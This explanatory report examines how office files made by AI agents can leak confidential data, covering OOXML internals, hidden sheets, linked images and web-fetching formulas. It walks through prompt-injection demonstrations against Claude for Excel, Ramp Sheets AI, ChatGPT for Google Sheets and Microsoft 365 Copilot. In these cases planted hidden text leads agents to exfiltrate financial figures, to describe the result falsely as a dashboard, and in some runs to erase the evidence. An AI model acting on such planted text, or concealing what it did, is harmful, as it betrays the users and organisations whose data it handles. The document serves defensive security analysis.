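# Office files produced by AI agents as covert data channels

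## What is an office file made of, and how can it leak data?

An office file is a spreadsheet, slide deck or text document, whether it is stored on a disk, exported as a PDF or kept online in a service such as Google Sheets. People used to make nearly all of these files by hand, but AI agents now make them too. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, for example to run code or edit a file. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced one such service, in which the user describes a spreadsheet, document or slide deck, uploads the data, and gets a finished file back.

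An agent producing an office file often has to read material that the file's eventual reader is not allowed to see, such as the full accounts or other clients' records. Security specialists call moving data to someone who is not entitled to it exfiltration, and an office file can do this in two ways. It can cause an outbound request, which is a network request sent when a program or server opens, previews, calculates or scans the file. It can also hold carried data, which is stored in the file but not seen by an ordinary reader.

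An invented workbook has both. A freight company asks an agent for a quarterly report to send to one of its clients, a furniture maker. The agent starts from the company's internal workbook and produces an Excel file that contains:

- one visible sheet, with the furniture maker's own shipments and costs;
- a hidden sheet that lists all the company's clients and the rate each one pays;
- a pivot table (a summary that Excel computes from a longer table) on the visible sheet, together with a stored copy of the rows behind it, which cover every client;
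- the company's logo, which the file does not contain but loads from a design agency's web server;
- an author field with the name of the employee who built the internal workbook.

The account manager looks at the visible sheet, finds the figures right, and emails the file to the furniture maker.

### Inside the archive

An .xlsx file is a zip archive. White (2009), in Microsoft's *OfficeTalk* column for programmers, suggests checking this by changing the file's extension to .zip and opening it. The archive contains folders of small files, called parts. Most parts are in XML, a text format that labels each piece of content with tags. The .xlsx format is called Office Open XML, or OOXML. Microsoft designed it, but other programs write it too. Tests in February 2017 for the Library of Congress' *XLSX Strict (Office Open XML), ISO 29500-1:2008-2016* looked at files from Google Sheets and LibreOffice.

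Microsoft's *Structure of a SpreadsheetML document* lists the parts of a workbook, including a main part that names the sheets and a separate XML file for each sheet. The freight company's hidden sheet is a complete worksheet part like the visible one, and only a label in the main part keeps Excel from showing its tab. A shared table holds most of the text, with one copy of each distinct string from all the sheets, so the names of the other clients are in the same list as the visible column headings. The pivot table has a further part for its cache records, which Microsoft describes as a cache of the source data, and this part contains the copy of the rows behind the summary. The author's name is in a part for document properties.

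Relationships connect the parts of an office file. Each one is an entry in a small XML file and gives an identifier, a type (image, stylesheet, worksheet) and a target. To open the office file, a program reads the top-level relationships and follows them from part to part. Several parts can point to the same target. White gives the example of a corporate logo that appears in many places but is stored only once in the archive.

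Only the relationship files and the list of content types in an Office file have special names, according to the *Office Open XML Overview* (2008) from Ecma International, the body that first standardised the format. The other names are conventions. Microsoft's programs reliably put the main text of a Word document at the same path, but the Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/Open Packaging Conventions (OPC)* warns programmers never to rely on this. A checking script that looks only in the usual places can therefore miss a part that Excel or Word would find.

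Most relationships point to another part of the same archive. Some point outside it, and these are the ones that can produce an outbound request. A relationship's target mode is internal unless its entry marks it as external. All the information about an external target's location is in the relationship entry. For the freight company's logo, the sheet's drawing contains only an identifier, and the web address is in the accompanying relationship file.

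Because external relationships are marked, a short program can list every one in a workbook without interpreting the worksheets. Ordinary hyperlinks and linked pictures both carry this mark, but their relationship types differ. A hyperlink does nothing until somebody clicks it, while a program may fetch a linked picture as soon as it displays the page. The list can also miss a web address inside a formula, because the address is stored in the formula's text in the worksheet part and need not appear among the relationships.

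Word documents and slide decks are built the same way from different parts. A .docx file has a main document part and, if the author used them, separate parts for headers, footers, footnotes and comments. In a .pptx file, each slide, layout, master and page of speaker notes is a part. OpenDocument, the native format of LibreOffice, is also a zip archive made mostly of XML, but it uses fixed path names instead of OOXML's relationships.

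Ecma International describes PDF as a format for delivering a visual facsimile of a finished document. Exporting to PDF normally prints only the visible pages, which leaves out hidden sheets and a pivot table's stored rows, but a PDF has its own links and metadata (data about the file, such as its author and date). A live Google Sheet stays on Google's servers, which also run its calculations, and people share it by granting access. It has no archive to open until somebody downloads a copy.

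### Requests and carried data

A web address can contain data. When a program requests a picture from a server, the server's owner can log the full address, including any text someone has added to it, even if the picture doesn't exist. Simon Willison, a programmer who has collected dozens of these attacks on his blog, describes the common form, in which an attacker gets a chatbot to display an image whose address contains the user's private data. In May 2026 he reported a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened one, images in it triggered requests to outside sites. Linked pictures and certain formulas in office files can leak data in the same way.

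Data leaves this way only if a program fetches the linked address. That program may be Excel on the reader's laptop or software on a server that makes previews or scans attachments. Fetching even a fixed address with no data in it reveals something, because the server's owner learns when the request came and from which network address. The design agency that hosts the freight company's logo could tell roughly when the furniture maker opened its report.

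A recipient can read data carried inside a file without a network connection, so blocking web traffic doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The recipient has to look for the data, but that takes little skill. Excel's own menu can unhide a sheet, and double-clicking a figure in a pivot table can bring up the rows behind it. The sender gets no sign that anyone has looked.

Carried data becomes a leak when the file crosses a trust boundary, the line at which it passes to people or systems that aren't allowed to see everything its maker could see. The client list in the freight company's file is harmless until the account manager sends the file outside the company. An outbound request can leak data earlier, while the file is still with the person who made it. Researchers at PromptArmor, a firm that sells AI security, demonstrated this with Claude for Excel in November 2025, when they extracted figures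 from a financial model that its user had not sent to anyone.

For the example workbook the leaks come out as follows.

| Content | What leaks | To whom | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sheet | Nothing; the client should have it | | |
| Hidden sheet | All clients and their rates | The furniture maker, and anyone to whom it forwards the file | Someone unhides the sheet or opens the archive |
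| Stored pivot rows | Every client's shipments | The same people | Someone expands the pivot table or opens the archive |
| Linked logo | Time of opening and network address | The design agency that runs the server | A program or server fetches the picture |
| Author field | An employee's name | The furniture maker, and anyone to whom it forwards the file | Someone reads the file's properties |

The two entries that send nothing over the network are the most damaging. The logo leaks the least information, and a security team watching web traffic might well notice it.

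### Three ways an agent makes a file

Some agents work inside the application. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes an editing mode that changes the open workbook directly, and Anthropic offers an add-in that fills in templates and edits pivot tables. These agents start with whatever the workbook already contains, so the freight company's client list could end up in a client's report without anyone putting it there. If an agent writes a formula that fetches data from the web, Excel may also run it immediately. Anthropic's *Claude in Excel* describes a confirmation pop-up for functions that fetch outside data, access the file system or run commands.

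Other agents write a program that creates the file without opening Excel, usually with a ready-made library for the file format. In Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, the program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that ideally has no network access. A workbook built from scratch can be very clean, because it contains only what the code and its library put in. If the code instead loads, edits and saves an existing workbook, parts of the old file may remain.

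How isolated the sandbox is depends on the settings. Network access is on by default for individual subscribers to Claude, so that the agent can install software packages from approved sources, and off by default for new Enterprise customers. Anthropic warns that someone could trick Claude into sending data to an outside server, and says that switching off the network "eliminates this risk entirely". That is fair for requests made by the agent's own code, apart from an exception the same page notes for connections to outside tools. But the file can still leak data. The user downloads the workbook, including the hidden sheet, and opens it on an ordinary computer with an internet connection, where any external reference (anything that points to content stored outside the file) works as usual.

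The third way is to save the finished file straight to cloud storage, as Claude can do with Google Drive. The folder's sharing settings then determine who can read the file as soon as it is saved, so it may cross a trust boundary although nobody sent it. The storage service may also process the file before any person opens it. At least one demonstration has already involved files that an agent saves. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) published three attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot for the security firm Cato Networks, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists a saved file link among the ways data can leave. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no real attack that used them.

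### Why a leak happens

Prompt injection, in which an AI reads planted text and follows it as an instruction, is the cause with the most public demonstrations. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the file's contents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Spreadsheets are exposed because much of their content comes from elsewhere. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists the usual sources as benchmark figures copied from websites, exports from customer databases with free-text fields that outsiders can fill in, incoming emails that software turns into rows, and templates from suppliers. It also documents spreadsheet attacks against Claude for Excel and the spreadsheet agent of the finance company Ramp. In both, the planted text was formatted so that a person would overlook it.

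Office files can contain small programs called macros, and Microsoft has built up defences against them. PromptArmor, which sells protection against attacks that use plain text instead, argues that these defences do not apply to such attacks. It is right that a macro filter does not detect dangerous plain text, but this does not settle whether other defences stop the request that follows.

Willison describes the danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. Removing any one of them stops the attack, and the means of sending is generally the easiest to remove. Office files make that harder, because even if a company cuts an agent off from the network, an employee can still send the data out by attaching the agent's workbook to an email. The attacker does have to be among the recipients or reach one of them, so this route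 is more limited than a web request, which any server can receive.

An agent can leak data through carelessness, without any attacker. When it turns an internal workbook into a client report, it may hide the client list instead of deleting it, perhaps because formulas on the visible sheet still use it. People have long made this mistake too, but agents produce more files, and the person who sends one did not build it and may not know what it started from. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Excel* advises against using the tool for final client deliverables without human review. The account manager in the example did review the report, but he checked only the numbers, which were correct.

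The last cause is a model acting on its own. It puts data into a file, or adds a request, because this serves an aim it picked up in training or during the task, not because of a planted instruction or a mistake. The demonstrations against Claude for Excel, Ramp and Microsoft 365 Copilot are not examples of this, because researchers supplied the instruction in each one.

A finished file rarely shows what caused a leak. A hidden sheet looks the same whether an attacker asked for it, the agent failed to remove it, or the model deliberately included it without being asked. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the record of what the agent read and did. The remedy depends on the cause. Better instructions may prevent careless leaks, but they are a weak defence against an attacker who can also give the agent instructions.

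### Is this a covert channel?

The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson (1973), *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if the service can read only what the customer gives it, it may still pass that data on to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He also pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in the form of wrong results.

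Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are messages the service has good reason to send, such as a bill. The service can encode information in the bill, and its owner must get a copy. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". For instance, a service might vary how heavily it computes while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed.

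Under Lampson's definition, a hidden sheet is not a covert channel. The agent plays the role of his service, and the workbook it delivers falls between his stored file and his bill, since everyone expects it and someone will read it. Later writers widened the term to include storage channels, and a still looser sense covers any path that moves information although it was not meant for communication or nobody watches it as such. The stored pivot rows and the author field fit that loose sense reasonably well. Even so, the term suggests more cunning than most of the public cases involved. They used ordinary, documented features, such as linked images and formulas that fetch from the web, and worked because nobody was watching those features. A message that a model hides in the wording or digits of a normal-looking report (steganography) would be closer to what Lampson meant.

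Lampson's analysis fits office files better than his label does. He requires that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined as well. When an agent in a sandbox writes a file that Excel later opens outside it, the effect is much the same as if the agent had called Excel directly. Lampson also estimated that if the bill had a sufficiently rigid form, a service could use it to smuggle out only a few bits or tens of bits. Claude's file tool allows files of up to 30 megabytes, or about 240 million bits, and almost no one fixes their form in advance.

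## How can a spreadsheet formula send data out?

Most spreadsheet formulas work only on cells in the same workbook, but a few fetch something from another computer. As with a linked picture, the requested address can contain data, so a formula that seems only to import a picture or an exchange rate can also send out confidential figures. Security researchers have written about this since at least 2014. AI agents make it easier to exploit because they write formulas, often right after reading the confidential figures.

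### Functions that contact the network

Excel and Google Sheets both have an IMAGE function, which loads a picture from a web address and displays it in a cell. Excel also has WEBSERVICE, which fetches data from an address and, according to Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function* page, works only on Windows. Google Sheets has four functions that import web content, such as a table on a web page or a news feed. Other functions keep a cell linked to live data, such as share prices or figures in a company database.

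An attacker needs a function that accepts any web address, because the request must reach a server whose log the attacker can read. IMAGE, WEBSERVICE and Google's import functions all accept any address. Excel's share-price function is much less useful, since it contacts a data supplier that Microsoft has chosen. A formula that creates a hyperlink also accepts any address, but someone has to click the link.

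An IMAGE formula added to the freight company's workbook could join a web address to the contents of another cell, such as the rate that one client pays. When Excel calculates the formula, it requests the combined address, and the server's owner can read the rate in the log. An agent can also read the cells, summarise them and type the summary into the address as plain text. This suits an attacker who has never seen the workbook, because the agent works out which figures matter.

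Microsoft limits each WEBSERVICE address to 2,048 characters, or roughly 300 words of English. That is too little for a customer database but plenty for the main figures of a financial model.

A spreadsheet program normally calculates a formula when someone enters it, and again when a cell it depends on changes. In Google Sheets, three of the functions that import web content also check for updates every hour while the document is open, even if nobody has changed anything, according to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*. Entering the same formula again also triggers a new request, though reloading the document does not. So one formula can contact the same server many times in a working day.

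Both companies show a warning before such a formula can send data out. Google Sheets displays a banner the first time someone adds an import or image function to a spreadsheet, and blocks these functions until an editor allows access. That permission covers the whole spreadsheet, and the other editors no longer see the banner. To withdraw the permission, an editor has to go back to an older version of the file. So if a colleague allowed access last year to import exchange rates, a malicious formula added today would probably bring up no banner. Once access is allowed, the spreadsheet's functions can contact any address unless an administrator has restricted them, as Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* explains.

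Excel's warnings depend on where the file came from and what the user has trusted before. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* presents them mainly as protection against web beacons, which are images or other links that report back to a server when someone opens a file. By default, Excel asks the user before it activates data connections or linked data types (cells connected to an online source). Microsoft's *IMAGE function* mentions a similar message for pictures, and Excel does not load a picture if its address redirects to another one. These defences are designed for dangerous files made by strangers, and they work less well when an agent adds the formula to the user's own workbook.

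### Formula injection before AI agents

Attackers could plant formulas in other people's spreadsheets long before AI agents wrote spreadsheets. *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities* (Kettle, 2014) introduced the technique as formula injection. It targets websites that let staff export data to a spreadsheet, often as a CSV file, which is a plain text file with one line per row and commas between the values. The attacker types a formula into a form on the website, for example as the answer to a survey question, and the website stores it as text. When an employee later exports all the answers and opens the file, the spreadsheet program treats that text as a formula and calculates it. The formula can then send the other people's answers to the attacker.

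An essay called *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* showed the same attack in Google Sheets, which at the time sent the data without warning. It also pointed out that the formula ran with the permissions of the administrator who opened the export, and could pull in data from another spreadsheet if the attacker knew its identifier. Google's banner now guards against requests sent without warning, but the same permissions problem arises with agents.

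Formula injection is now a standard category of software flaw. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File* lists 440 recorded vulnerabilities, though a record means that someone found a weakness, not that anyone attacked it. *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities* (Karl, Bettels and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with Kettle's post, cites cases in products from Workday, IBM and SAP. Karl, Bettels and colleagues also built a scanner and ran it on 45 open-source web applications. In eight of these, text from a user could reach an exported file, and four of the eight were vulnerable. Some of the others were safe by chance, for instance because the user could enter only a number.

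Karl and colleagues also tested which spreadsheet programs would send a web request from a formula in a CSV file. The desktop and online versions of Excel did, as did LibreOffice and OpenOffice. Five others did not, including Google Sheets, Apple Numbers and Airtable. Google Sheets probably sent no request because of its permission banner, since its functions can fetch web content once an editor has allowed it. The researchers found the programs' warnings unclear and thought users might skip them.

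A website can prevent formula injection by changing any value that looks like a formula so that the spreadsheet program treats it as text. None of the four CSV libraries that Karl and colleagues examined did this, so developers using them had to add the protection themselves.

That protection no longer helps much when an agent is working in the workbook. The attacker can ask the agent in plain English to write a formula, and an export filter that looks for formulas would miss the request. The agent then creates the formula inside a workbook that the user already trusts.

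### Claude for Excel

Anthropic opened Claude for Excel to a limited group of testers in October 2025. *Claude for Excel*, its help page from that month, warned that the company's own tests had found ways to manipulate the add-in into leaking information through formulas. The page said that users could approve all of Claude's actions, and it listed IMAGE among the functions this applied to. On 18 November, PromptArmor documented an attack in which the user approved the action and the data still leaked.

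PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes the demonstration, which went as follows:

1. A user started from a blank workbook and built a financial model with confidential revenue, costs and projections.
2. The user copied a set of industry growth figures from an outside source into a second sheet, to compare the company with its competitors. The copied cells also contained instructions in blue text on a blue background.
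3. The user asked Claude to summarise the model against the industry figures and create a visualisation.
4. Claude followed the hidden instructions, which presented the attacker's server as a tool for generating charts. It asked for permission to edit the sheet, in a request labelled "Add visualization" that did not show the formula.
5. The user agreed. Claude put an IMAGE formula into an empty cell, with a summary of the confidential model in the web address, and Excel requested the picture.

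The attacker's log then contained revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The server sent back a single white pixel, which nobody would notice on a white sheet. Claude told the user that it had inserted a professional financial dashboard.

The approval step failed because it covered only the visualisation, which the user wanted. The user would have had to read the formula to learn that the picture came from an unknown server and that the picture's address contained the company's figures.

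Excel gave no warning either. PromptArmor identified at least five circumstances in which it stays silent:

- the user created the workbook on their own computer;
- someone has marked the workbook as trusted;
- someone has marked the folder that contains it as trusted;
- the user has already enabled linked data types in the current session;
- the user's settings always allow linked data types.

The first applied in the demonstration, and it is an ordinary way for a financial model to begin. The other four depend on someone having granted trust earlier, which can seem sensible at the time. Microsoft advises users who are sure of a file's external content to move the file to a trusted location rather than weaken their security settings. That is good advice if the file's contents stay the same, but if an agent later adds a formula, Excel trusts that too.

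In some runs Claude also removed the evidence, which PromptArmor describes as inadvertent. It checked the cell a fraction of a second before the picture had loaded, concluded that the formula had failed, and replaced it with a normal Excel chart. Excel had already sent the request containing the data, but the saved workbook no longer contained the attacker's address, so inspecting the workbook alone would not have revealed the leak. The add-in can record its actions in a separate sheet, but the user has to switch this feature on, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude for Excel* as of June 2026.

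Anthropic changed the add-in within days. When PromptArmor tested it again on 24 November, after the public beta release, it showed a new warning for formulas that can contact outside servers. The warning, later described in PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, is red and shows the full formula. This fixes the main fault of the old request, since a careful user can now see the address before agreeing.

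The retest also found that the new warning did not always appear, and PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. A simple check for the names of risky functions would be more reliable, because it would not follow instructions in planted text. The warning also left out certain invisible characters, so even a user who read the formula closely could miss data in it. Planted text could now also enter the add-in through files and images uploaded to the chat.

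Anthropic had meanwhile made Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the default. PromptArmor found it much more resistant to prompt injection, though not immune. Users could still choose Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the demonstration, and the hidden instructions still worked on it. By February 2026, Anthropic offered only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in the add-in, so the retest is weak evidence of how today's models would respond to the same text.

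Anthropic's June 2026 help page lists more functions that trigger a confirmation than its first version did, including those for share prices, translation and company databases. It still lists IMAGE under "file system access", although the function fetches pictures from the web. Anthropic also tells customers to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets and to review its confirmations carefully. The advice about trusted spreadsheets is hard to follow. In the demonstration, the workbook was the user's own, and the danger came from a table of growth figures that an analyst might paste in without checking it.

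### An agent that asked nobody

Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, has a web-based spreadsheet with a built-in agent, Ramp Sheets AI. PromptArmor tried nearly the same attack on it in early 2026. The user again had a confidential financial model and imported industry statistics into a separate tab. This time the statistics contained instructions hidden in white text on a white background. When the user asked the agent to compare the two, it inserted an IMAGE formula that sent the model's figures to the attacker's server.

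This agent edited spreadsheets without asking for approval, and the request went out as soon as the agent inserted the formula, so even a suspicious user would have had no chance to refuse. The user could have found the formula afterwards, but only by looking for it.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and said the report had arrived while it was switching disclosure programmes. It announced a fix on 16 March, two days after confirming receipt but 25 days after the first report. The published correspondence doesn't describe what Ramp changed, and PromptArmor reports no retest, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent now asks for approval, cannot write such formulas, or has some other protection.

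### A script instead of a formula

PromptArmor's third demonstration also began with planted text, but the data did not leave through a formula. OpenAI had recently launched an extension that puts ChatGPT in a Google Sheets sidebar, and it had over 185,000 downloads in less than a month. The extension could run scripts, which are small programs that work with the permissions the user has granted it. While a formula sends a request to one address containing whatever the agent put there, a script can open and read documents and use their contents to determine its next step.

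In PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, a user working on an internal financial model imported a sheet that contained hidden white text. When the user asked ChatGPT to help integrate the imported data, it followed the hidden text and ran a script that the attacker controlled. The script sent the financial model to the attacker's server. It also found a link in the model to a budget spreadsheet, copied that workbook, and searched it for more links. In total, the script copied 12 workbooks, although only one sheet contained the planted text.

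The user had told the extension not to apply edits automatically, but this made no difference, probably because the setting controls changes to a workbook and a script that copies data out does not change the workbook. The sidebar's stop button could not interrupt a script once it had started. PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use the same access to cover the sidebar with an imitation of ChatGPT or open a pop-up for collecting the user's password.

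Some readers objected that the user had told ChatGPT to follow a workflow written in the imported sheet. This makes the demonstration a little weaker than the other two, in which the user asked only for a comparison or a chart. But people often make such requests when a supplier's template comes with instructions, and updating a model from a template doesn't require sending a dozen workbooks to an outsider.

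PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and received an automated reply. It followed up twice, heard nothing more, and published its findings on 25 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then replied publicly that the company had missed the report because of a gap in its disclosure process. The team member said OpenAI had removed the model's ability to generate code in Apps Script, Google's language for automating its office programs, and expected this to eliminate the risk. OpenAI was also reconsidering how it isolates the extension and planned to review similar features in its other products.

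PromptArmor had also criticised OpenAI for not telling users that the model could run scripts or that planted text could manipulate it. In July, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* told users to check formulas and changed cells before sharing a workbook, but still did not mention prompt injection. Checking the cells would have revealed nothing here, because the script did not need to leave anything in the workbook.

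### How the cases compare

| Product | Approval | What leaked in the demonstration | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel, November 2025 | Required, but the request did not show the formula | A summary of one financial model | A warning with the full formula, which did not always appear on retest; a more resistant default model |
| Ramp Sheets AI, February 2026 | None | Figures from one financial model | Fixed on 16 March 2026, according to Ramp; method not published |
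| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026 | The user had switched off automatic edits, but the script ran anyway | 12 workbooks | OpenAI removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code |

All three were demonstrations in which researchers used a financial model set up for the test and a server that PromptArmor controlled. None of the disclosures reports a real victim. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to make such attacks look serious, but what the vendors said and did supports its account. Ramp and OpenAI acknowledged the reports and changed their products, and Anthropic had described the same type of leak before PromptArmor published anything.

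The demonstrations show that such an attack can work, but not how often. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so planted text might fool the model once in two attempts or once in fifty. Even a low rate might be enough for an attacker who can put the same text into a widely copied data set.

OpenAI's fix is the easiest to defend in theory, because if the model can't produce a script, planted instructions and user fatigue don't matter. But the extension can no longer do useful work that needs a script. Anthropic kept the functions and gave the user better information, which preserves more of the product but relies on the warning appearing and on someone reading it. PromptArmor describes a further weakness in GPT for Excel and Sheets, where a single approval covers later edits in the same session, so a user who approves a harmless change may also be approving an attacker's formula that comes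 later.

In each demonstration, the user had asked the agent to do something. But CVE-2026-26144, an Excel flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2026, could make Copilot send data out without the user clicking anything.

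## Can a file leak data when nobody opens it?

An unopened file can leak data if a server processes it. Cloud storage services such as Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint run software on the files people save there, and some of that software may contact outside addresses. In one of Cato Networks' *ReLeak* demonstrations, Microsoft's servers sent out confidential data from files that nobody had opened.

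### What a server does with a saved file

Storage and email services commonly do four things with an office file:

- **Preview.** The server converts the file into something a browser can display. If the file links to a picture instead of containing it, the server has to fetch the picture or leave a gap.
- **Thumbnail.** The server makes a small image of the first page, which raises the same problem with linked pictures.
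- **Search index.** The server extracts the words so that people can find the file later. This needs nothing from outside the file.
- **Link scan.** Security software checks whether links lead to malware or fake login pages. It can look up each address in a list of known bad sites, which sends nothing to the site itself, or it can visit the page.

Services differ in which of these they do and in whether their servers fetch outside content. A link scanner that visits pages matters most here, because it opens ordinary hyperlinks that would otherwise load only when a person clicked them.

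Suppose the freight company's agent saves the client report to cloud storage, and a preview server fetches the linked logo. The design agency's log then shows a request from the storage provider's network, possibly before the account manager has sent the report to anyone. The agency learns less from this than from a request by the furniture maker's computer, which would reveal when and where the client read the report. But if the logo's address contained a client's rates, the agency would still receive them in full.

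Most of an office's usual defences would miss this request. Excel's warnings don't appear because no one is running Excel. The company's firewall and web filter monitor traffic from its own network, but this request starts in the provider's data centre. Security software on the laptop would detect, at most, a file going to the company's usual storage service. The provider could block or log the request, but customers usually can't see the traffic from its background software.

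### ReLeak

The three *ReLeak* attack chains, which Cato disclosed on 3 December 2026, all begin with a malicious email to someone who uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search the user's work emails, chats and files. The second uses office files, and Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describe it in news reports. It works as follows:

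1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee doesn't open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email while gathering material for its answer.
3. Copilot follows the instructions as if they were part of the task. It collects confidential information that the employee is allowed to see, and saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with that information in it.
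4. Microsoft's background software processes the saved file, and the data goes to the attacker's server.

In Cato's tests, the last step happened one to eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot ended. The employee could already have closed the chat, and did not need to open the file, click a link or approve anything. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", although the employee still has to use Copilot.

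Neither news report identifies which background process made the request. The description fits a link scanner, or a preview server if the link was to a picture. The difference matters to a company trying to protect itself, because removing linked pictures from files would stop a leak through previews but leave ordinary hyperlinks for a scanner to follow. PDFs were included too, so exporting to a "finished" format did not prevent the leak.

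The other two chains did not need a file. In the first, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser automatically loaded the image through Bing, whose servers passed the data to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a 2025 Copilot attack of the same name that also used automatically loaded images. SearchLeak, which the data-security firm Varonis (2026) disclosed in June, needed one click on a link. In ReLeak's third chain, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly from a sandbox, although Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox had no network traffic in or out.

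| Chain | How Copilot passed on the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | An image in its answer | Microsoft's Bing servers | 15 November |
| CVE-2026-124132 | A link in a saved office file | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Code run in the sandbox | The sandbox | 17 September |

CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. In every row, the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's side, so blocking the attacker's address on the customer's network would not have stopped any of the three.

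Microsoft has a filter meant to catch planted instructions before Copilot acts on them, but according to Faisal, it failed to block any of the chains. Cato's team, which had also discovered EchoLeak while still called Aim Labs, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since then. This is a fair complaint about the filter, but Copilot had also gained the ability to write files and run code, and each ability created another way for data to leak.

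### How strong the evidence is

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published its demonstrations. Faisal's introduction attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that no customers were affected, but the article itself attributes the finding to Cato and words it more cautiously. The difference matters because Cato cannot see the requests that Microsoft's servers make for other customers. Microsoft could in principle search its logs for similar files and requests, so a clear statement from Microsoft would be much better evidence that nobody had used the flaw.

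Cato, like PromptArmor, has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Microsoft's fixes support its account. It is less clear how reliably the attack worked, because the news reports give no success rate for the final version. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers found the attack by directing AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. Those early refusals are less reassuring than they look, because an attacker with a Copilot account could practise in the same way before sending anything to a victim.

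Little official information on the file-based chain was available as of early December. Two of the three catalogue entries were still reserved numbers without a full description, and Antipov could not confirm severity scores for the image and file chains. The third flaw, in the code sandbox, had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, raised from 7.4.

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox first, in at most about seven weeks. The file-based flaw stayed open until 11 November, 83 to 105 days after the report. It may have taken longer partly because file processing is harder to change. A sandbox is supposed to have no network access, so Microsoft could restore the block, but previews and security scans may need to reach outside addresses.

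Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, which protects all customers at once with nothing to install, but customers cannot check what changed. Microsoft might have prevented Copilot from saving files with such links, which would close the route that Cato found. Or it might have stopped its background software from following the links, which would also protect against files with the same kind of link that came from another company's agent or that an employee uploaded by hand. Faisal does not say which Microsoft chose, so saved files in general may still cause outbound requests.

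A company can look for past leaks by searching its storage for files that Copilot created before 11 November and checking the outside addresses in them. A file that leaked data would normally still contain the link, whereas in some runs of the Claude for Excel demonstration the agent had replaced the formula. Finding nothing would not rule out a leak, because someone may have deleted or edited the file since.

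### An Excel flaw with the file as input

In ReLeak, the agent produced the office file that carried the data out. With CVE-2026-26144, the Excel flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2026, an attacker's workbook would instead be the input that triggers the leak. Copilot's agent mode would provide both access to the data and a way to send it out.

Little else about the flaw is public. Vulnerability trackers disagree on its severity score and on whether a user has to act for the attack to work. The second disagreement affects how relevant the case is to unopened files. An attack can be called zero-click because the user needn't click on anything inside a workbook, even if somebody has to open the workbook first. An attack through a file that the agent read on its own while working on another task would be more serious. Without a public account of the attack, the flaw is good evidence that a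 malicious workbook can make an agent leak data, but weak evidence that this can happen when nobody opens the file.

Microsoft could correct its file processing for all customers at once, but a flaw in Excel itself normally remains on a computer until the customer installs the update.

### Is "do not open it" still good advice?

Advice not to open suspicious files dates from a time when most of the danger came from programs on the reader's own computer. It still helps against those, because someone generally has to open the document in Office before a malicious macro runs or desktop Excel calculates a formula that sends a request.

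The advice assumes that somebody has a reason to be suspicious. In the ReLeak demonstration, the employee's own assistant created the file in the employee's own storage, so it would look like any other finished work. The employee might not have noticed it within eight minutes. The original email was more suspicious, but leaving it unread didn't help because Copilot read it anyway.

In an office that uses agents, what can read a file matters more than whether a person has opened it. Moving a suspect workbook to a shared folder for the security team to examine later may expose it to preview software, a link scanner and any agent that searches the folder. It is safer to delete the workbook or quarantine it where agents and ordinary file processing cannot reach it. Files that an agent creates have to be checked for outside addresses before they are saved to the cloud, because they may already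 have leaked data by the time a person reviews them there.

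## What do linked images, links to other files and remote templates do?

An Office file can make the program that opens it contact an outside server, even if the file contains no formulas. Documents, slide decks and workbooks can all refer to pictures, data or templates stored elsewhere, which the program may fetch. Researchers publicly described the risk of these external references in 2000, and hacking groups have since used remote templates in real attacks.

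Most external references are easier to catch than formulas, which may assemble an address only when Excel calculates them. The address of a linked picture or a remote template is fixed text, so if an agent has put a client's rates into it, a reviewer who looks at it can read the rates.

| Reference | When the program sends a request | What an outside server can learn | What the user usually sees |
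|---|---|---|---|
| Linked picture, sound or video | On opening the file, or on displaying or playing the item | Time, network address, any text in the requested address | The item, or a notice that Office has blocked it |
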